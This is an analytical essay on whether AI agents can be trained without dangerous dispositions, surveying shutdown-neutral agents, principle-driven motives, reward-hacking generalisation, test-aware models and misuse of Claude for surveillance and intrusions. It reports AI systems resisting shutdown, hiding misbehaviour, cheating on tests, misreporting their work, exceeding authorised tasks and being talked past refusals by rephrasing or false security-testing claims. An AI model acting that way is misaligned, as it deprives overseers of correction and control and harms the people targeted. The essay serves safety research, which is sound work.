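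A better reply is that agents outside training choose between lotteries, and a Neutrality+ agent doesn't choose between those at random. It will make long-term investments and work steadily towards them. The drawback is instead that it won't spend resources just to make a long run more likely. Suppose it has a 10% chance of the long run and could raise this to 90% by spending half a coin. It won't spend the half coin, even though doing so would raise its average from 1.9 coins to 8.6. The designers want this if the money would go on blocking the shutdown button, but it loses value for no benefit if the agent only had to write a short message asking its user for more time.

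The loss doesn't apply to every way an agent might stop working. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so breaking down in the road doesn't count as shutdown for a rubbish-collecting robot. The robot can compare crossing through traffic with waiting for a gap, as any maximiser would, because the shutdown signal arrives at the same time either way.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. Thornley imagines one that can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it works legally, it has a 99% chance of going on to earn another $100, but if it steals, people will almost certainly shut it down first. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing about $3. The agent still steals, because stealing earns a dollar more than working when the two runs are the same length. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down, retrain it to care about the law, and repeat this for each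 new fault they find. This is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but it works only for mistakes that people notice and can tolerate happening once.

### What a neutral agent might still do

POST removes only the agent's preference about when it shuts down. Suppose the paperclip agent could take over some computers and raise its output from 5 paperclips to 8 in a short run, and from 10 to 16 in a long one. It has the same reason to do this as any other agent that wants paperclips. A short run gives it less time to use the computers, but it still gains at every length. POST also leaves an agent with a reason to cheat on a test if cheating would raise its score.

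A neutral agent may also prevent its own shutdown by accident. Thornley gives the example of an agent that builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. Several separate ways to shut the agent down would help. Thornley is also fairly optimistic about any helpers the agent creates, because exact copies would be neutral too, and building a capable helper that isn't neutral would probably require its own difficult training process. But neutrality doesn't guarantee that every helper will accept shutdown.

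Neutral agents can have a motive to plan their shutdown around news they expect to receive. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent earns $2 in a short run whatever the news. In a long run it earns $2 after bad news and $5 after good news, which averages $2.50 because most long runs follow bad news. Building a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only after good news raises the long-run average to $3.33 and leaves the short-run figure unchanged. The agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1, because it would then earn less in both short and long runs. The robot resembles the mechanical arm that Soares and colleagues described. Thornley relies on such commitments usually being expensive enough to deter the agent.

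He also argues that a neutral agent will misbehave openly, because it won't sacrifice anything to hide its misbehavior just to avoid being shut down. That would make retraining much easier. But the agent may have other reasons to hide. If the owners of the computers would lock it out once they discovered it, hiding would get it more paperclips however long it runs, so a neutral agent would have the same reason to hide as any other agent.

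## Can training give agents motives that reject dangerous actions?

A neutral agent that wants paperclips will still take over other people's computers, because this gets it more paperclips however long it runs. A person who wanted paperclips just as much might leave the computers alone because they belong to somebody else. Some researchers hope to train agents that, like this person, keep their goals but refuse certain ways of achieving them.

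In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that safety depends mainly on whether an agent rejects rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing control. If it reliably rejects them, its preferences about the distant future matter much less. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, but he was speaking only for himself.

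### Judging the action

Suppose that lying today would prevent an agent from telling five lies next week. An agent that wants to minimize the total number of lies would tell today's lie, and so would one that wants to minimize only its own. An agent with a prohibition on lying would refuse, even though it expects to tell five lies later, because it considers only whether its current action is a lie.

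Carlsmith wants AI agents to ask of each action whether it follows their instructions, rather than try to obey as much as possible over their lifetimes. An agent that wanted to maximise its lifetime obedience would have a reason to resist an instruction to shut down, because it can't obey anything once it is off. An agent that judges only the present action shuts down when told to, and therefore doesn't meet Thornley's condition that an agent cares only about results.

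Such an agent could still work towards distant results. If its user told it to increase a company's profits over ten years, it would plan ahead because the instruction requires it. It would not value the profits for their own sake, and a new instruction could end the project. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who works hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it. He expects companies to want agents that plan over years, but sees no strong commercial reason to build agents that care about the whole future of the universe.

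Carlsmith identifies four things that determine whether an agent goes rogue: how much it wants the power it could gain, how averse it is to the means, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option. The office agent gains 0.15 in expected utility by disabling its automatic stop, so an aversion worth 0.10 wouldn't prevent this. But if the agent also saw a 20% chance of getting caught, and valued getting caught at −0.5, that would deter it by another 0.10. The total of 0.20 would exceed the gain, and the agent would leave the stop alone. Good security can therefore make up for a weak aversion. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares neglect this when they assume that an AI could take over so easily that even a little ambition would be enough.

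A valuable enough task can outweigh a principle with limited weight, just as it can outweigh a fixed penalty for tampering. An absolute prohibition avoids this problem, but Carlsmith expects it would make the agent so careful to avoid breaking the rule that it would be of little use. He would give each principle a large but finite weight, which developers would have to get about right.

Another objection is that an agent with principles is incoherent, since no fixed preference about the number of lies explains why it accepts five later lies to avoid one now. Carlsmith replies that we can describe the agent as having a utility function that changes over time. Today it cares about not lying today, and tomorrow it will care about not lying tomorrow. He knows of no coherence theorem that rules this out. He also thinks such changes may put the agent at only a small disadvantage in practice, since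 charisma and energy seem to contribute more to people's success than immunity to money pumps does.

### Does the principle have to be exactly right?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modern training gives AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would be catastrophic. Carlsmith, whose essay is partly a reply to the book, finds it plausible that the drives will be strange. He also accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals would lead to a worthless future if an AI pursued them hard enough. But he thinks principles about actions can tolerate more error than long-term goals can.

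He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If honesty keeps the first AI safe, schmonesty will keep the second safe, as long as the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations the second AI actually encounters. He compares this to recognising cats. A program can classify new photographs of cats correctly without having exactly the human concept of a cat, but a program that tried to create the most catlike image possible would need a more accurate concept.

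Language models have an advantage here because they learn roughly what human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness mean from human writing, before anyone trains them to act on those concepts. This eases the old worry that a machine will take instructions too literally, as GPT-4o's reply to Thorstad about curing cancer suggests. But as Carlsmith points out, knowing what people want is different from caring about it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway.

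The comparison with photographs also leaves out the pressure that a difficult goal puts on a principle. A cat classifier only classifies the photographs people give it, whereas an agent comes up with its own options and looks for ones that work, so it may find the cases where schmonesty allows what honesty forbids. As the earlier safety filter example showed, small gaps become much more dangerous when an agent searches thoroughly.

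Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". If developers train an agent not to lie, it may find a way to take control without lying. Its understanding of the world may also change so much that its old concept of lying no longer applies properly. He thinks the problem is worst for an agent with very many routes to power, since a few prohibitions would leave most of them open. He is more hopeful about agents of intermediate ability, which people can keep away from most of those routes and use for safety research. Relying on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than humans seems extremely dangerous to him.

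### Agents driven by virtues

The LessWrong post *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven AIs* considers agents whose basic motives are virtues, such as being a loyal friend. The author accepts that some version of instrumental convergence applies to agents that care only about outcomes, so they would seek power unless their goals were very specific, but doubts that it applies to agents driven by virtues. Even if an agent learned a distorted version of loyalty, taking over the world would not obviously be the best way to practise it. The agent could still plan, but its goals would come from its virtues.

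One reply, in *Is there instrumental convergence for virtues*, was that power helps with virtues too, since an agent that values equality might seize power to enforce it on everybody. This is a danger if the agent wants the world to contain more equality, but not if it only wants to treat others as equals in its current actions. The author conceded that either kind of agent is conceivable, and that predicting which kind developers will get requires an argument about how virtue-driven AI would come about.

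Another commenter doubted that virtues could guide a capable agent. An agent that cares about outcomes has a general method, which is to predict what each action will lead to and take the one with the best outcome. The commenter knew of no comparable method for turning intelligence into loyalty. A programmer who wrote a rule for each situation would soon need far too many, as Yudkowsky argued about regulations. Others replied that acting virtuously also takes intelligence, because a good friend has to judge what will help. Language models make this objection less serious, since they can already judge whether many kinds of action are loyal without a separate rule for each.

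The most important objection concerned the planning. The planner has no reason to seek power if the virtues give it only easy, limited tasks, but for a very hard task, such as protecting people from other dangerous AIs, gaining enough power to take over may be the easiest way to succeed. The author replied that the virtue might also limit which actions the planner considers. That would make the agent safe only if the planner stays within the limit even when breaking it would help with the task, and nobody in the discussion explained how to ensure this.

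### What training actually teaches

Developers can't safely test whether an agent would reject a real chance to take control, because they might not be able to recover if it failed. In an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test the agent in safe situations and hope that its behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. People can often make this kind of prediction about one another. Carlsmith says he can be confident that his best friend won't kill him, even if the friend has never had the opportunity.

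Testing AI agents is in some ways easier than testing people, because researchers can quickly and cheaply put the same agent in a huge number of situations. But testing gets harder as agents become more capable. For example, an agent that is very good at manipulating people may be dangerous to talk to at any length, so developers can safely study it in fewer situations.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training carries over to new situations, using mazes simple enough for them to control each agent's whole training history. Each agent saw a picture of a maze and earned a reward for reaching an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout training, and others switched to a second goal halfway through. Brown and Young then tested 108 agents in mazes containing pairs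 of objects, many of them new to the agent. They ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs and recorded which object it went to first.

The rewards in training didn't determine what an agent would do with a new pair, so it could have behaved erratically. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score for each agent, with

Chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

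If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B about 73% of the time and A over C about 88% of the time. The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the remaining pairs. They were right for about 90% of those pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had specified.

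After the second stage of training, agents also kept seeking features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't have them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned to value the new feature much less. For example, an agent that first learned to seek red crosses and then red rings would care less about rings than if the first goal had not been red.

This could be a problem if safety training comes late. Suppose the first stage rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and the second rewards it for finishing them without exceeding its permissions. If language agents learn as the maze agents did, the second stage may strengthen the drive to finish while teaching little respect for permissions. Language agents are very different from agents trained to find coloured shapes in a maze, so this would need testing. Brown and Young also found that reversing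 the order of two goals with a shared feature could significantly change the agent's final preferences, and developers could compare training orders in language agents the same way.

### When a bad habit spreads

Training a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in others. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper in which Betley and colleagues found that models trained on a task such as writing insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated ways.

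*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern with reward hacking. When models began to exploit flaws in their reward, they also did clearly worse on tests for other kinds of misalignment. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such change. This suggests that an agent's dispositions don't develop independently, so a developer who accidentally rewards cheating may also weaken the agent's other principles.

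Researchers can limit the spread with inoculation prompts, which tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. Models that learned to cheat under these prompts had misalignment scores very close to those of models that never cheated. The prompts seem to prevent the model from learning a more general lesson from the cheating, but they don't remove the cheating itself, so they do little for a user whose coding agent edits the tests.

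The researchers then tried to produce the same protection by training a model on artificial documents meant to teach it that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. By every measure, the training instilled this belief. The model expressed it far more often than the original model did, even in debates and under hostile questioning, and described its own cheating more favourably. But *Shallow Beliefs* reports that this training did not stop the misalignment from spreading. A model can therefore express a belief and defend it under pressure without the belief affecting its behaviour as expected. Developers who train a model on a description of good principles can't conclude from its answers that it will act on them.

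Good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to work with tools either. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a misaligned model received standard training on human feedback, then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

The evidence on how long safety training lasts is more encouraging. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether agents stay safe when developers later train them to be more helpful, testing each agent on 72 tasks it had not trained on. One AI model rated the training examples and a different one rated the results, so an agent couldn't do well just by learning one rater's habits. According to *ClawSafety*, safety persisted, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between agents and chatbots.

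### How much can the situation change?

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study mathematically whether an agent that doesn't avoid shutdown in one environment also won't avoid it in a similar one. They model environments as Markov decision processes, as Turner and colleagues did, and treat shutdown as entering a set of safe states that the agent can never leave.

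Their first theorem is about agents that get close to the highest possible reward. Suppose that in one environment, every policy within 0.1 of the highest possible reward reaches shutdown in fewer than 50 steps on average. Then in any environment whose structure and rewards are close enough to the first one's, every policy within 0.05 of the highest possible reward reaches shutdown in fewer than 51 steps on average.

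The theorem excludes agents that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that they can leave. For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step after shutting down and nothing before, so it shuts down immediately. If we add a sleep state that gives a reward of 1.001 per step and lets the agent wake up at any time, the agent goes to sleep and never shuts down. Gunter and colleagues prove that adding such a state can make a safe agent unsafe, however small the change to the environment.

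Their second theorem covers systems such as language models, whose behaviour is a fixed function of their input. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, and texts with similar numbers tend to produce similar outputs. If the inputs during use differ only slightly from those in testing, the theorem shows that the probability of shutdown can fall by only a limited amount.

This gives developers some reason to expect that an agent that accepts shutdown in tests will still accept it when the request is worded slightly differently. They can infer much less about how an agent will behave when it moves from a supervised test to a real opportunity to escape. Neither theorem provides a way to get a safe agent to begin with. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, or to influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it eventually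 shuts down.

### When the agent recognises the test

A large improvement in test results can be misleading if the agent knows it is in a test. Suppose an agent never hides its actions when it recognises a test, but otherwise hides them 20% of the time. If it recognises 40% of tests, evaluators will find hidden actions in 12% of all tests. If further training leads it to recognise 95%, evaluators will find hidden actions in only 1%, although the agent behaves just as badly in real use as before.

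*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can behave well in tests but not in real use. Its good behaviour may be fragile, because the model learned to respond to features that tests happen to share. Or the model may have different aims and use signs of a test to decide when to behave well. Evaluators who see only its behaviour in tests can't tell these cases apart. The model doesn't need to be certain that it is in a test, because any consistent difference between tests and real use is enough for it to behave differently.

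Reading the model's written reasoning may help, but it can be hard to interpret. Carlsmith says that examples of such reasoning published by OpenAI and by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, give him a rather creepy impression of a strange, alien mind. But he thinks most of the power-seeking that researchers have seen so far served goals people can understand, such as completing a task or being helpful. He also criticises researchers who count every case of strange misbehaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. That criticism seems fair for ordinary situations, but when misbehaviour would benefit the agent, good behaviour is strong evidence only if the agent didn't realise it was being tested.

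### Automated training against ten failures

Developers might make up for unreliable methods by trying many of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. They defined power-seeking as taking harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage.

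For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed one of its own and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again. They couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the benchmarks as training data.

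Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raised a model's result from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, for example, scored 0.5. They then took the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on just one benchmark. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

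The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. For each one, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains remained when Chen and colleagues retrained larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. The trained models also did better on almost every failure in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the results did not carry over, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered.

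To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their results and had about 150 attempts at each failure, while the people could not revise their proposals.

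Monitors also found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, about 2.4%. Usually the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues did not report any method from these attempts as a success. They warn that an agent more intent on a high score could cheat in ways that are harder to catch, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on agents to make other agents safe.

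In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, so the examples produced only part of this good behaviour.

The training reduced several dangerous dispositions with little measured loss of ability, which is the best evidence in this section that such dispositions can be removed without making agents much less capable. But the ability tests didn't include long projects, where seeking power would be most useful and giving it up might reduce performance most. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make agents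 better at such projects. Automated researchers can work only on failures that somebody knows how to measure, and some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days, when each test is slow and expensive.

### Do larger models resist training more?

If competence brought the dispositions back, more capable models should be harder to steer away from them. Hoscilowicz, whose prompt-ending experiment showed how easily wording changes InstrumentalEval results, also compared models of different sizes. The table lists how often their replies showed convergent behaviour. The "thinking" models reason at greater length before answering.

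| Qwen3 model | Told to put the objective first | Told to accept human overrides | Refused when told to accept overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained, 4 billion parameters | 71.8% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Instruction-trained, 30 billion | 81.7% | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| Thinking, 4 billion | 81.7% | 9.9% | 2.8% |
| Thinking, 30 billion | 73.2% | 4.2% | 21.1% |

With the restraining ending, the larger models gave no more convergent replies than the smaller ones, which counts against a sharp loss of control between these two sizes. With only 76 scenarios, the two instruction-trained models differed by about one reply, so the results don't show that larger models are easier to restrain.

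The last column shows that the larger models refused about a fifth of the scenarios, and Hoscilowicz attributes part of their low rates to these refusals. Refusing is the right response to some of the scenarios, but a company gets no work from an agent that avoids power-seeking by declining the task. An agent that does the job but leaves out the harmful step would be more useful.

### A model that went beyond its instructions

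OpenAI faced this problem with a much more capable agent in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

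According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, however, Jain said the new model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. A defender of inseparability would expect greater persistence to come with more violations, since an agent that keeps trying when the permitted methods fail has more occasions to try forbidden ones. But the two changes may have separate causes. OpenAI might have rewarded persistence more effectively than it rewarded staying within limits, in which case better training could fix the problem without making the agent give up sooner.

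OpenAI seems to think more training is worth trying. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company will keep the underlying model for further reinforcement learning. If a later version is just as persistent but stays within its permissions, that will suggest the failure came from a gap in the training. If each attempt to make the agent respect its permissions again also makes it give up sooner, OpenAI will have measured a safety tax on the long, difficult work it wants its agents to do.

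## Which dangers remain if agents lack these dispositions?

Even if training stopped every agent from seeking power, deceiving its overseers or resisting correction, agents would still do what people ask, and some people would ask for harmful things.

### Obedient agents and harmful users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how one consultant used Claude to build a national surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile operators, which have about 25 million SIM cards between them, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise people by their voices when they change SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number.

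Nothing in this account suggests that Claude wanted power or resisted correction. It did engineering work for its user, and a more obedient agent would have served him at least as well. A disposition to refuse harmful work might have helped, and it is compatible with corrigibility because an agent can decline a task and still let its operators switch it off.

Claude's refusals in other cases were inconsistent. It refused when Iranian security units asked it outright to profile people or write propaganda, but it often helped them build surveillance software. It also refused a Chinese user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

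An agent may also not know what its work is for, and training it to be honest doesn't stop its users from lying to it. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers recovered from a compromised server. The attacker gave vague orders such as "recon this", and Claude found the weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. He usually overcame its reluctance by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. Claude and OpenAI's Codex objected most often after the break-ins, when he asked how to make money from the stolen data.

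### Danger without generality

Some AI systems could do great harm without being agents or general-purpose. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological capabilities, and that many organisations are building such models. The article is commentary and gives no measured case. If it is right, such a model might have no dangerous dispositions to remove, because the goal and the plan would come from the expert. Developers would then have to control who can use the model or what it can do.

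The evidence for cyber attacks is more direct. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's analysts found a server running a system called exploit_agent. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, writes an attack and runs it against sites that haven't updated. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers run the whole sequence without human involvement.

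exploit_agent is only a partial example of a narrow system because the models inside it are general, but its job is narrow and hardly needs general models. Even failed attempts at this kind of work make more work for security researchers. After updates for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out in October, hundreds of supposed attacks that didn't work appeared online, and researchers had to check each one.

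### Instructions that leave something out

Harm doesn't require a malicious user either. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) compares AI agents to genies that grant wishes literally. In one of its examples, an agent told to maximise a company's profits decides to eliminate regulatory oversight. An agent with no tendency to seek power would presumably not do this. The essay also says that YouTube's recommendation system maximised engagement by promoting controversy and misinformation. This example is better evidence of a danger that would remain, because a recommender can do this by choosing one video at a time, without gaining any resources or hiding anything from its operators.

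Language models understand ordinary requests much better than a literal genie would, but they can't supply facts that nobody gave them. Suppose somebody asks the office agent to free up space on a shared drive by deleting files that nobody has opened for a year. Nobody has told the agent that some of those files are the only copies of records the company must keep for ten years. A colleague notices after ten minutes and tells the agent to stop. It stops immediately, but at 200 files a minute it has already deleted 2,000.

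### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that could arise without any one user or instruction being at fault, even if every AI system followed the goals people had specified for it. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and judgement, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Voting and consumer choice may become less effective. A government that needs people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to take some account of what they want, and people would lose this kind of influence too if institutions no longer needed them.

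One of Anthropic's surveillance cases suggests how this could happen. A Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts, any of whom could have refused the work, done it slowly or talked to a journalist. It is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. An obedient AI system makes this kind of surveillance much less dependent on people's willingness to do it.

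People can also gradually hand over control to an AI system because its advice is good. Suppose a manager checks every recommendation the system makes, finds no errors, and checks 10% fewer each month. After a year she checks about 28% of them. If the business then changes in a way that makes the advice worse, she will miss most of the mistakes, even though the system never tried to gain influence over her. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this kind of loop mathematically, with a person's reliance on advice changing over time. An AI's influence can therefore grow even if it is confined to answering questions.

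Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for early signs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, searching for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, users asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell why. The study measures effects on individuals, so it is only indirect evidence about whole societies.

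### Who would pay the safety tax?

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put pressure on firms that keep people in charge, because oversight takes time and money. Firms that use safe agents would face the same pressure if removing the dispositions makes those agents perform worse. Customers may add to this pressure without wanting a power-seeking agent, because they prefer one that doesn't give up when it meets an obstacle. Gwern describes a similar incentive in arguing that agents outperform tools.

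Suppose two firms share a market worth 100 and charge the same price. Each can sell an unsafe agent or a safe one that performs 10% worse, and every customer buys the better performer. If both firms sell the same version, each earns 50. If only one sells the unsafe version, it earns 100 and its rival earns nothing. Each firm therefore earns more by selling the unsafe version, whatever the other does. Both end up selling it and earning 50, the same as if both had sold the safe one.

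The table shows how three changes would affect one firm's earnings. In the second row, courts make firms pay damages equal to 60% of what they earn from the unsafe version. In the third, a regulator imposes a fixed fine of 120 and catches offenders half the time, so the expected fine is 60. In the last, 60% of customers prefer the safe version despite its lower performance, but will buy the unsafe one if no firm sells the safe one.

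| Condition | Safe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers choose on performance alone | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Damages of 60% of unsafe earnings | 50 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Expected fine of 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 | −10 |
| 60% of customers prefer the safe version | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |

With the fine or the cautious customers, each firm earns more by selling the safe version, whatever its rival does. Damages that grow with sales work only if each firm expects the other to sell the safe version. If its rival is already selling the unsafe version, a firm earns 20 by selling it too and nothing by selling the safe one, so both may stay unsafe. This kind of liability may therefore also require some agreement between the firms. The fine does not deter a competitor that the regulator cannot penalize.

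In a market with two firms, a firm earns more by switching to a safe agent only if most customers prefer one, but with more firms a smaller share is enough. If ten firms sell equally popular unsafe agents, each earns 10% of the total. If 30% of customers prefer a safe agent, the first firm to offer one earns 30%. This would keep a safe agent on sale, but the other 70% of customers would still be using unsafe ones.

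The example leaves out many things that affect real companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that competition doesn't always make products less safe, partly because reliability has benefits. A bank may value an agent that exceeds its permissions less than a slightly weaker one that doesn't. Firms are also harmed by any disaster they cause, although this may restrain them less than one might expect. If selling the unsafe version brought a 20% chance of a disaster that ruined both firms, a firm that switched alone would still earn 80 on average, versus 50 if it stayed safe.

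Firms that can watch and respond to each other over time have more reason to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) takes up a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. It models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety advances at a fixed rate. In one pattern of behaviour it examines, the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a two-firm model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which the firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A safety tax has the same difficulty, since a firm that can't inspect its rival's agent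 doesn't know whether the rival has accepted it too.

The evidence on what developers do is mixed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) claims that American and Chinese developers are choosing to minimise the tax, and cites laboratories that closed their safety teams. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra counts against this as a general claim. But it was one decision by a company that already had a leading model on sale, and a developer that was behind might have chosen differently.

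Some users won't tolerate the inconvenience of safeguards. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that he had seen people switch to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards caused them too much friction. Anthropic was trying to stop these people, so their behavior is weak evidence about ordinary customers. The study by Sharma and colleagues offers better evidence, because it found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A developer that trains on such ratings could unintentionally make its assistant worse for people, and could lose approval by correcting it.

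### What correction is worth

Removing dangerous dispositions is still useful, mainly because it lets people notice and correct an agent's mistakes. Suppose a faulty agent does one unit of damage each day. If it hides nothing, and its operators notice and switch it off after 10 days, the total is 10 units. If it conceals the damage for 100 days and then resists shutdown for another 20, the total is 120. If it could resist permanently, the damage would have no such limit. The benefit is largest when instructions are badly stated, because the person who gave them usually wants to fix them. Even then, some damage is permanent, like the office agent's deleted records.

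Correction helps less against misuse, because the person who controls the agent is the one causing the harm. Anthropic's ban on the consultant in Mali stopped his work with Claude, but the platform kept running on other models inside the country. Outsiders would still find such a system easier to shut down than one that also resisted shutdown, because they would only have to overcome the people running it.

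The danger of gradual disempowerment depends largely on whether people would respond in time. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that each change in their scenario reinforces the next, whereas real societies also interpret what is happening to them, organise against it and sometimes reverse course. Agents that neither deceive people nor resist correction would make such a reversal easier. But Jedlička also warns of major social conflict, and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself.

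His objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would go unopposed, but people also have to notice the problem while they still have some influence. Some users in the study of Claude conversations recognised that their messages did not sound like them, but only after sending them. The manager who now checks 28% of her system's recommendations can go back to checking them all if her company still employs people who can tell when one is wrong.
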